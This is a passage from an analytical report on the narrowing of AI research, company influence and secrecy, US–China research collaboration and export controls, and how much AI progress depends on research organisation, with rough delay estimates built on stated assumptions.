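These results make sense if AI's communities have adopted the same methods but kept separate literatures. A vision researcher who switches from a specialised network to a transformer writes a paper that reads more like a language paper. That brings the clusters on the map closer together and reduces the average distance between papers. But the researcher still cites earlier vision work, so the ratio of observed to expected citations stays high. The paper may also cite as many disciplines as before,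 and its entropy does not measure whether a thousand other papers cite the same ones.

So the merging that Li and colleagues describe and the narrowing that Bekkerman and colleagues describe could be largely the same change. One advantage is that an improvement to the transformer can now help language, vision and robotics at once. The drawback is that fewer groups are developing separate traditions that others could borrow from later.

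*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared tools and benchmarks built up momentum behind language models and narrowed the search for better methods. The claim about momentum fits the conference data well, but counting papers can't show whether there were better methods to find.

### Earlier evidence

Concern about narrowing predates ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues used software to sort AI preprints posted up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. Two measures of topic diversity, entropy and Rao-Stirling diversity, rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and then stagnated from 2017. A third measure, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many people work on each. It rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off.

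The rise after 2012 suggests that deep learning did not simply crowd out everything else. For several years, the boom brought in new applications and problems faster than it displaced old ones. Stagnation is a milder finding than the "narrowing" in the paper's title, although some of the robustness tests showed a decline.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and efficient use of graphics processors, while academics did more work on health, law and evolutionary algorithms. The gap became much less certain when they compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. In nine of twelve versions of that analysis using entropy-like measures or Rao-Stirling diversity, the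 difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The group with the least diverse research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. If this is right, moving researchers from companies to elite universities would do little to broaden the field.

The clearest evidence that AI research draws on a narrow range of disciplines comes from natural language processing. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 papers in that field. The share going to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Citation diversity fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, measured as 1 − Σ *p*², where *p* is each field's share of citations. This is Rao-Stirling diversity with every pair of fields at distance 1.

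The share of citations outside computer science that went to linguistics fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020, the largest drop of any field, while the share going to mathematics and psychology grew.

In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle and colleagues divided all scholarship into 23 fields, with computer science as one of them. Li and colleagues used finer categories, which helps explain why they did not find the same steep decline in variety. If language researchers stop citing linguistics and start citing computer vision, Wahle and colleagues' index falls, but Li and colleagues' categories may show no loss of variety.

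Sutton's bitter lesson is that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a field. Someone who accepts it would not regret that AI papers cite linguistics less, since citing a narrower range of work could as easily be a result of progress as an obstacle to it.

But many language researchers were unhappy about it. Wahle and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which most respondents said that their field should do more to use insights from other disciplines, but believed that their colleagues did not care about this. That looks like the kind of institutional barrier that economic theory predicts, in which individuals want more breadth than the community rewards. It is also a reason not to read too much into the fact that Genewein and colleagues do not list narrowness as a bottleneck.

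### Who sets the agenda?

Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The most capable systems come from a few organisations.

Companies are less dominant in published research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that named a company as a funder rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because a company's own employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. Klinger and colleagues looked at authors' employers instead and found that fifteen companies took part in about a quarter of AI preprints between 2015 and 2019.

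Company-funded papers are disproportionately influential. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of them were highly cited in 2018–2022, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies might fund stronger researchers, so this doesn't show that the money caused the influence. Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, but these papers cited one another only about 2% more often than they cited other work.

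Companies have more influence over the agenda through what they release. The number of papers on language models nearly tripled in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, then almost quadrupled by 2025. At the main language conference, papers with "large language models" as a topic rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Academics made this shift without any funding body ordering it, because ChatGPT showed thousands of them that the technology worked and gave them something new to study. Papers on older methods also became harder to justify.

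Companies sometimes intervene directly. According to Klinger and colleagues, Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models that its own staff had co-written. The dispute ended with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's work on AI ethics, leaving the company. Klinger and colleagues say both were dismissed, while Google said that Gebru had resigned. The dispute shows that a company can have reasons to discourage criticism of its main research direction, though not how common such pressure is.

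Companies have also hired many academics. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top research institutions moved to industry. This may be changing. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, states that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that they took jobs in academia rather than industry. If that continues, universities will have more people to explore neglected ideas.

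Universities will lack computing power. In 2020, researchers were already writing about a "compute divide" that separated large companies and their elite university partners from smaller institutions. Good recent figures for universities are scarce, but the computing power behind leading models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's report. If a university had doubled its computing power every year from 2022 to 2025, it would have eight times as much as it started with, but the gap between it and the leading models would still have grown four- or fivefold.

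Academics who lack computing power can still have ideas and test them on a small scale, but they usually depend on a company to find out whether an idea still works in a large model. This makes the companies gatekeepers even for ideas they did not produce.

### The decline of open publication

Companies have also become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they describe their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release.

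Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition added new indicators and applied stricter standards to several others. It also scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, much more than the average, and that the ranking of the top companies changed considerably. Stricter standards for every company would not obviously cause these changes, so some companies probably did become more secretive.

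Other counts show the same pattern. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only 4 were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. According to United Nations University's summary, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, even though outside estimates of training compute keep rising. The most likely explanation is that companies have stopped reporting the size of their biggest models.

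These figures cover only the disclosure of finished models, and a company could keep its training data secret while publishing its best research ideas. There is some evidence that companies are also withdrawing from joint research. Li and colleagues found that the share of machine-learning papers with a company author dropped sharply to 11% in 2020–2024, and that cross-border collaboration also fell. They suspect that companies moved the work to their own teams. However, they identified company authors by searching affiliations for words such as "tech", which might count Georgia Tech as a company, and the share rose in computer vision over the same period.

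Gnewuch and Ruas raise a similar possibility about the decline in company-funded papers after 2020. Companies may need conferences less now that they can attract attention through their own websites and preprints.

### What published papers miss

The studies of breadth described above all rely on published papers, so they provide little evidence about what happens inside the companies that build the leading models. Klinger and colleagues noticed this gap and expected the unpublished research to be mostly applied work, which would make company research even narrower than it looked.

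That was a reasonable guess when companies still published their main methods, but it's weaker now that they hold back their most important work. Published papers can't show whether a company is running a dozen unconventional projects in secret or five companies are secretly repeating the same experiment. If companies are duplicating work this way, the field is wasting more effort than its papers suggest.

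Conference papers also lag behind work at AI companies. Khanbayov and Kurban's test identified "reasoning and test-time compute", the approach behind o3's success on ARC in December 2024, as an emerging topic only when they applied it to papers from 2025. Anyone judging the field's breadth from conference papers in 2024 would have underestimated a research direction that OpenAI had already used successfully.

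Counting papers also gives each project the same weight, whether it used one graphics processor or ten thousand. If four topics each have a quarter of a field's papers, as before, the entropy of the papers is 1.39. But if one of those topics receives 97% of the experimental compute and the others 1% each, the entropy of the compute is only 0.17. These shares are invented, but AI research could plausibly look similar, with many varied small academic projects and nearly all the large experiments devoted to a few methods.

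For forecasts of superintelligence, how compute is distributed across research directions probably matters more than how papers are, because companies use large experiments to decide which methods to adopt. Companies could publish the rough share of experimental compute that each direction gets without revealing their methods. Those figures would be better evidence of how narrow frontier research is than a larger survey of papers.

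## Is AI research splitting between countries, and does that slow it down?

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. But they collaborate less than the size of their output would predict, and this gap has grown since 2000. It is harder to tell whether the gap slows AI down, because researchers can learn from people they never work with, and a policy that slows one country's companies may have little effect on the best models in the world.

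### How common is international collaboration?

Estimates of the share of AI papers with authors in more than one country vary widely. *Internationalizing AI* (Tang, Li and Ma, 2021) puts it at 15.7% of the 1.3 million co-authored AI papers and patents from 1950 to 2019. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) found that it had reached nearly 50% by 2020 in selected conferences and journals. A 2026 Chinese index report, covered in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), puts it at 29.9%. These studies cover different years and count different publications, so the differences between their figures do not show a trend over time.

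Researchers in the United States and China write many AI papers together, but these are a small share of the field. They co-wrote more than 46,000 in a decade, according to Jassem's *Chart of the week* (2025). At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (about 3%) had authors from both countries, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*.

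The trend also depends on which country's papers are counted. Zhou and colleagues found that American papers were increasingly likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers had become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017. Both can happen when China's output grows faster. Suppose each country starts with 100 papers, including the same 10 joint papers. If the United States grows to 120 papers, China to 200 and joint work to 14, the joint share rises to about 12% of American papers but falls to 7% of Chinese ones.

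### Are the United States and China drifting apart?

We can only judge whether two countries collaborate a lot or a little if we know how much collaboration to expect. In 2021, France co-wrote fewer papers with Tunisia (52) than with Italy (198), but it accounted for 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and only 5% of Italy's, so its tie with Tunisia was in a sense stronger.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, built this idea into a statistical test. They collected 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and recorded how many papers each pair of countries wrote together each year. For every year they then generated 500 random networks. In these, each country kept roughly the same number of partner countries and the same total number of collaborations, but its papers were free to fall among different partners. The score for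 each pair is

z = (observed papers − expected papers) ÷ standard deviation

Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its average score over 2017–2021 is above 2. This is a demanding test, because two countries that collaborate often need roughly three times as many papers as expected to pass it. In the model, the standard deviation for such a pair is about as large as the expected number of papers.

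The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical connections, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Their joint papers increased steadily over the period, but the expected number increased faster, so the shortfall grew. The same happened with citations between the two countries.

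Gallo and colleagues describe this as polarisation into two spheres of influence. They measured the gap carefully and got similar results when they randomised the networks in two other ways. But the case that politics caused the gap is weaker, for three reasons.

First, the gap was growing in the 2000s, long before the trade war and the current controls on technology. Second, most of the largest producers of AI research are drifting apart by this measure. Britain, Germany, France and Italy collaborate significantly with smaller European countries but not with each other, and a cold war is not a plausible explanation for that. Large research communities may find more of the partners they need at home.

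Third, countries' movements towards each pole do not always match their alliances. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China. But South Korea, Poland and Taiwan, which all depend on American military support, have moved the other way. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both, so ideas can still pass between the United States and China through third countries.

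The collaboration data also end in 2021, so they don't cover the years since ChatGPT was released. They may be incomplete too, because Gallo and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, and dropped papers that had no location. According to Jason Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex list their authors' institutions.

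### More recent evidence

Li and colleagues used conference papers through 2024 to measure cross-border collaboration as the share of co-author pairs from different countries. In machine learning, this share fell to 4.952% in 2020–2024, much lower than in earlier periods and in other subfields. They suspect that worsening relations between the United States and China contributed.

Missing data could explain much of the drop. The share of machine-learning papers with a company author also fell steeply in the same period, as it would if the database had lost many authors' affiliations. The figure also fits poorly with WIRED's count, which found that work between the United States and China made up about 3% of NeurIPS papers in 2025. Li and colleagues estimate that such work made up about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning. If that share still held in 2025, roughly a third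 of all NeurIPS papers would be international, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than one in twenty pairs of co-authors being in different countries.

Elsewhere, the share of papers with an international team rose, reaching 40% in computer vision and 31% in language research. But the share of pairs of co-authors from different countries fell in every subfield after an earlier peak. Bigger teams would produce this pattern even if researchers were as open to foreign colleagues as before. If a team with one foreign member grows from three people to six, the international share of its pairs falls from two thirds to one third.

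Chinese research as a whole now includes more international papers, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 fields in the study between 2018 and 2022. But China's total output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and papers with only Chinese authors grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. The number of international papers therefore rose by almost two-thirds, from about 140,000 to 230,000, while their share fell from 23% to 18%.

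The share fell by 17 percentage points in psychology, but by only 3 to 6 points in the more sensitive fields of computer science, physics and engineering. This is the opposite of what one would expect if American security policy had driven the decline. Wagner argues that scientists put up with the extra trouble where a partnership was valuable and let weaker ones lapse.

Wagner also suggests that Chinese computer scientists changed their wording to avoid attention. In a sample of papers with Chinese authors, the term "facial recognition" disappeared after 2018, and "agriculture" became far more common. But "face recognition", which means the same thing, declined by about 31% both in those papers and worldwide. This part of the study is preliminary, and "facial recognition" may have disappeared only because the sample was small.

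None of these studies can count collaborations that never began, because a database of papers doesn't record a researcher's decision not to email a possible partner in Beijing.

### Do joint papers advance the field more?

The most direct evidence that collaboration helps AI research comes from AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They counted the citations that about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2020 received in their first two years. They compared joint papers with papers from only one of the two countries, matching them by publication year, team size and the institution of the last author, who usually runs the laboratory.

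Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than the matched papers throughout 2005–2018. American-led papers gained no citations from having Chinese co-authors in the first ten years, but received significantly more in the last four, when the benefit was about the same for both countries.

The matching rules out the number of authors or a Stanford affiliation as the reason joint papers do better, but not the possibility that better researchers are more likely to collaborate abroad. Suppose strong researchers receive 20 citations per paper and others receive 10, whoever they work with. If strong researchers write 60% of the joint papers and 20% of the rest, joint papers will average 16 citations and the others 12, a 33% difference even though collaboration had no effect.

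AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who moved between the United States and China were more productive and more cited than colleagues who had not moved, and collaborated far more with the country they had left. For scientists in China who had come from the United States, 54% of collaborations involved American co-authors, compared with 3% for similar scientists who had not. Joint papers therefore probably come disproportionately from unusually accomplished scientists. Matching by institution does not correct for this, since a good university employs both scientists who have moved and scientists who have not.

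They did test one form of selection. Working across a twelve-hour time difference is tiresome, so perhaps people only finish such projects when the idea is promising. If so, joint papers by Canadians and South Koreans, who face a similar time difference, should also do better than their other papers. They did not, which makes the time difference an unlikely explanation, but the test does not address the researchers' ability.

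A joint paper could also get more citations because colleagues of both the Chinese and the American author hear about it. The extra citations benefit the authors but do not make the paper's idea better.

On the other hand, citation counts might miss some of the value of collaboration. A doctoral student who learns a technique from a foreign partner may use it in domestic papers for years. Any citations those papers receive would make collaboration look less valuable in a comparison of joint and domestic papers.

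Other studies have the same difficulty. *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* (Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller) examined 397,967 papers that apply AI to the life sciences and also found that international work had more impact. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated how much of its output across all fields each country would lose if its joint papers with China vanished, and found that the partners would lose a larger share than China. This calculation shows who relies on whom, but it overstates the loss from a real break, because researchers who lost a Chinese partner would presumably write other papers.

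### What happened after the China Initiative

A sudden policy change is a better test because it disrupts collaborations for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese threats to national security, especially those involving technology and intellectual property. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists, mainly over money and other resources from China. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in 2022 after heavy criticism.

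AlShebli and colleagues report that the economist Ruixue Jia and her co-authors found a marked decline in US-China collaboration in the life sciences after the NIH investigations. Scientists told Jia's team that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. In the version they published in 2024, Jia's team also found that American scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners in other countries.

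In 2023, Philippe Aghion and colleagues made a similar comparison among researchers in China. After the Initiative began, those who had previously worked with Americans produced less influential papers than those who had worked with Europeans.

Together these studies are decent evidence that breaking up collaborations does some harm, but other factors could explain part of the effect. The pandemic began soon after the investigations and may have affected scientists with Chinese partners differently from others. Scientists under suspicion also lose time to lawyers and paperwork, which would lower their output even if their foreign partners had contributed nothing.

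The results may not apply to AI either. Medical researchers often need each other's patients, samples or laboratories, but AI researchers can download most of what they need. Collaboration in AI also held up better. Joint research between the United States and China fell by 5% across all fields in 2021, according to ETO, a Georgetown project that tracks emerging technology. In AI it grew by 2.1% that year, its slowest growth since 2010, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Li and colleagues cite.

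Some of the pressure came from China. In 2020, its science ministry began encouraging scholars to publish in domestic journals and giving less weight to international ones, which makes a foreign co-author less useful to a Chinese researcher's career.

### How ideas travel without co-authors

AI researchers post most of their papers online before any journal or conference accepts them, so a student in Shanghai can read a paper from California on the day it appears. By contrast, the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side.

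Ideas also spread through open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters. Other researchers can run such a model, study its internal workings, adapt it to new tasks or use its answers to train another model. Researchers cannot tell from the parameters alone how the developer produced them, so the technical report that comes with the model can be just as valuable.

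The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best example of how research can spread between countries without international co-authorship. In 2024 it published a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, that needs less computing power. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that used the method to learn to reason through hard problems, along with a paper explaining how. Researchers around the world soon adopted the method.

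This channel has survived considerable political hostility. In autumn 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Yet Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its customers, as the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online points out in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order limits what government offices may use but does not stop an American researcher from studying the model.

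American researchers, however, can learn more from the best Chinese systems than Chinese researchers can learn directly from the best American ones. This is because leading American companies keep their best models and many of their methods to themselves, while Chinese companies have often released theirs. Even so, Chinese companies have kept up fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes a pattern in which an American laboratory releases a leading model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind.

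Researchers also spread ideas when they move between countries. Most AI scientists who moved to China between 2000 and 2020 came from the United States, and the largest group moving to the United States came from China. Migration depends more on politics than sharing preprints does, because governments control visas. It may also decline because Chinese researchers now have good jobs at home. More elite AI researchers work in China than in the United States, according to Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

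Preprints and open models probably replace much of what co-authorship provides, but not all of it. Papers tend to leave out failed experiments and small practical tricks, which people learn by working together. Gallo and colleagues also found that citations between the United States and China had not kept pace with the two countries' output, which suggests that reading is not a perfect substitute for collaboration.

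### Chip controls and sanctions

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies got around this by renting the same chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

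Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule. But the estimate is plausible, since a company with fewer chips must either train smaller models or spend longer training each one.

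Chip controls are only partly an institutional barrier, since they do not stop researchers from talking to each other or reduce the number of chips in the world. They mostly move experimental compute from China to other countries, because as long as chips are scarce, somebody else will take the ones that Chinese companies cannot buy or rent. Whether this slows the field depends on who would have used the chips better.

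DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, and its engineers found ways to reduce the computing power they needed. Some people argue that the controls therefore speed up algorithmic progress by forcing Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. But DeepSeek might have made the same improvements with better chips, since any company gains from lower costs. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were the company's main problem. More chips would also have let it test more ideas.

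Sanctions have interfered less with conferences and journals, because US export rules generally do not cover published research, but the limits of this exemption have caused confusion. In May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, though they could still submit papers and attend conferences. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE dropped the ban within days, once the US government had clarified the rules. Huawei's main AI laboratory still appears among the most frequent company collaborators at the general AI conferences that Li and colleagues studied.

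### Can rivalry speed AI up?

Rivalry also gives governments a reason to spend. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created the research agency ARPA, which later funded many of the first AI laboratories. Governments make similar arguments today. China's national plan aims to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a US commission on AI and national security warned that America could lose its technological lead to China.

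It's hard to know how much difference this makes now, because private companies supply most of the money. In 2020, American and Chinese start-ups received 82% of the world's venture capital for AI, about $44 billion between them. Investors hoping for a profit would have provided much of this even if the two governments had been friends. Still, fear of China helps American companies argue for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres, so the effect of rivalry could be larger than government budgets suggest. (Governments could also cooperate in order to slow AI down, in which case better relations would delay superintelligence.)

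Separate research communities might also make the field less narrow. If Chinese and American researchers lost touch, they might develop different approaches and could later borrow from each other. Zhou and colleagues found that the United States specialises in a broad set of topics, especially language and robotics, while China concentrates on computer vision and older statistical methods.

There is little sign that rivalry between countries is producing new research directions. The index report that Caixin covered found that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on fashionable topics, and that American research covers a wider range. Competition gives the company in second place a strong reason to copy what already works. Two competing countries may duplicate each other's experiments without exploring more alternatives.

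### One country or the whole frontier?

Much of the debate about working with China concerns national advantage. Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, for example, collects the views of experts who disagree about how open the United States should be. But a forecast of superintelligence depends on how fast the world's best AI system improves, regardless of which country built it. If Moonshot takes twice as long to release each model, China may fall further behind, but the date of the first superintelligence need not change.

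The frontier would slow only if the leading companies lost something they needed from the other country. The earlier formula for delay gives a rough idea of the possible size. As before, assume that half of progress depends on how research is organised and that the barrier lasts five years. The other inputs in this table are deliberately simple assumptions, not estimates:

| What the leading country loses | Research lost | Delay after five years |
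|---|---|---|
| Joint papers, which are 2.7% of the total and worth twice as much as others | 2.6% | About three weeks |
| Access to all Chinese research, half of which it would have duplicated anyway | 18% | About five months |
| Access to all Chinese research, none of which it would have duplicated | 36% | About eleven months |

The first row is based on the NeurIPS count and the assumption that researchers who write joint papers would write ordinary papers instead. The other two use mainland China's share of AI publications, which Hung puts at nearly 36% in 2025, up from under 5% in 2000. Both are calculated as if every paper were equally useful, which is obviously false.

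The table suggests that access to research matters much more than co-authorship. Ending joint papers would barely affect the frontier, even if each one is worth twice as much as an ordinary paper. Losing the ability to read Chinese research and use Chinese models could delay progress by months. The delay would also be far longer today than it would have been in 2000, when China produced fewer than one in twenty AI papers.

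The larger estimates of the delay are probably too high for the current frontier, because American companies led it in late 2026 and relied mostly on their own unpublished work. But China also does original research. It produced 20% of the most novel 1% of AI papers between 2000 and 2020, close to America's 23%, according to AlShebli and colleagues, who rated papers as more novel if they drew on unusual combinations of journals.

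So far, neither government has closed the most important channels for sharing research. Researchers in both countries still post preprints, and Chinese companies still release open-weight models. While those companies are behind, releasing models for free helps them attract users who would otherwise choose a better American model. A Chinese company that took the lead would have less reason to release its best model, and American researchers could lose access when they had the most to learn from it.

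## How much of AI progress depends on how researchers are organised?

The estimates of delay so far assume that half of AI progress depends on how research is organised. Breaking the growth of effective compute into its parts gives a rough check on that figure.

### The growth factors

Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare using natural logarithms, which add. The logarithms are 0.405, 0.916 and 1.099, for a total of 2.420. On this scale, algorithms supply about 45% of the growth, investment 38% and better chips 17%.

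If only the algorithmic part depends on how researchers are organised, the share *s* in the delay model is about 0.45, close to the assumed half. Suppose research efficiency is 70%, so the field makes 70% of the possible logarithmic gain in algorithms each year. The algorithmic factor then falls from 3 to 3^0.7, or about 2.2, and total growth from 11.25 to about 8.1. Ten years' worth of progress would then take about 11.6 years. If the barrier lifted after five years, the delay would be about eight months.

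The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. If it is 6, the higher estimate for modern models, 70% efficiency would reduce it to about 3.5. Total growth would then fall from 22.5 to 13.1, and ten years of progress would take 12.1 years. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, his is meant to include the training that models receive after pretraining.

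| Yearly algorithmic factor | Total yearly growth at full efficiency | Share from algorithms | Time for ten years of progress at 70% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 34% | 11.2 years |
| 3 | 11.25 | 45% | 11.6 years |
| 6 | 22.5 | 58% | 12.1 years |
| 10 | 37.5 | 64% | 12.4 years |
| 50 | 187.5 | 75% | 12.9 years |

The delay is much less uncertain than the algorithmic factor. Even if all progress depended on organisation, ten years of progress would take 14.3 years. Research efficiency affects the delay at least as much as the algorithmic factor does, and nobody has measured it for AI. If efficiency were 0.83, as one economic estimate of crowding suggests, and the algorithmic factor were 3, the delay over ten years would be only ten months.

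The calculation also treats investment as independent of research, but investors pay for data centres partly because models keep improving, so slower algorithmic progress could reduce spending too. If investment growth were also 30% lower in logarithmic terms, ten years of progress would take about 13.3 years. If investment stopped growing altogether, progress would be slower and algorithms would supply 73% of the remaining growth, so the organisation of research would matter more.

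The factors may already be out of date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing power and better methods both reduce loss, so the record alone does not show which caused the faster decline.

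### Many small improvements or a few big ideas?

One of the main sources for the threefold estimate is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, or 22,000 over the period.

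This kind of study infers progress from the results of finished models, so it can't easily show which inventions caused it. The study also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Ho later called this assumption "clearly false" and acknowledged that correcting it could greatly change the estimate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual causes of that progress by experiment. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each modern component saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, the transformer's main predecessor, together gave a measured saving of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual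 savings.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed 72% of that gain. "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data, contributed 16%. The other improvements they counted contributed about 12% combined.

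Genewein and colleagues say the opposite, that efficiency gains came mostly from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the LSTM results to budgets more than 100,000 times larger than those they had tested. Ho and colleagues had looked for innovations that become more valuable with scale and found that these contributed almost nothing. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers.

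If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the average efficiency of research matters less than the delay model implies. Losing 30% of the field's small improvements would have reduced its algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 by less than 4%, while finding the transformer several years late would have reduced them far more. This supports critics of narrow research in one way, since the main harm from narrowness would be overlooking an occasional large idea.

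The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. The older rule put too little of any increase in computing power into data. Later work traced the error partly to experiments on models that were too small. By 2023, the correction was worth about a 3.7-fold increase in effective compute, or roughly six months of growth. It is unclear how many companies had followed the old rule, so the actual loss was probably smaller. DeepMind found the error by redoing work that OpenAI had already done, so duplicated research is not always wasted.

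### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data. Ho compares GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7, so data supplied about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They trained only small models, tested them on fairly easy questions, and used only public methods and data. Leading companies might have made more progress on design in private.

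A shortage of unconventional theorists probably does little to slow data work, much of which consists of filtering web pages, generating synthetic examples and paying people to write new ones. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. Secrecy about training data could slow this work more, because several companies may be paying to discover the same filtering tricks.

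### Does algorithmic progress need bigger computers?

If a method's advantage grows with scale, a company can make measured algorithmic progress just by using the same method on a larger computer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a series of increasingly large models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the 45% that the growth factors assign to algorithms would then be due to investment and chips, and *s* would be lower.

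Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is small for companies' own measurements. AI companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, when they had only slightly less computing power, so growth in scale would inflate the result only slightly. This is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it. The argument also does not remove the problem from public estimates of the growth factor, since some of them cover a decade in which training budgets grew enormously.

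### Are researchers or experiments in short supply?

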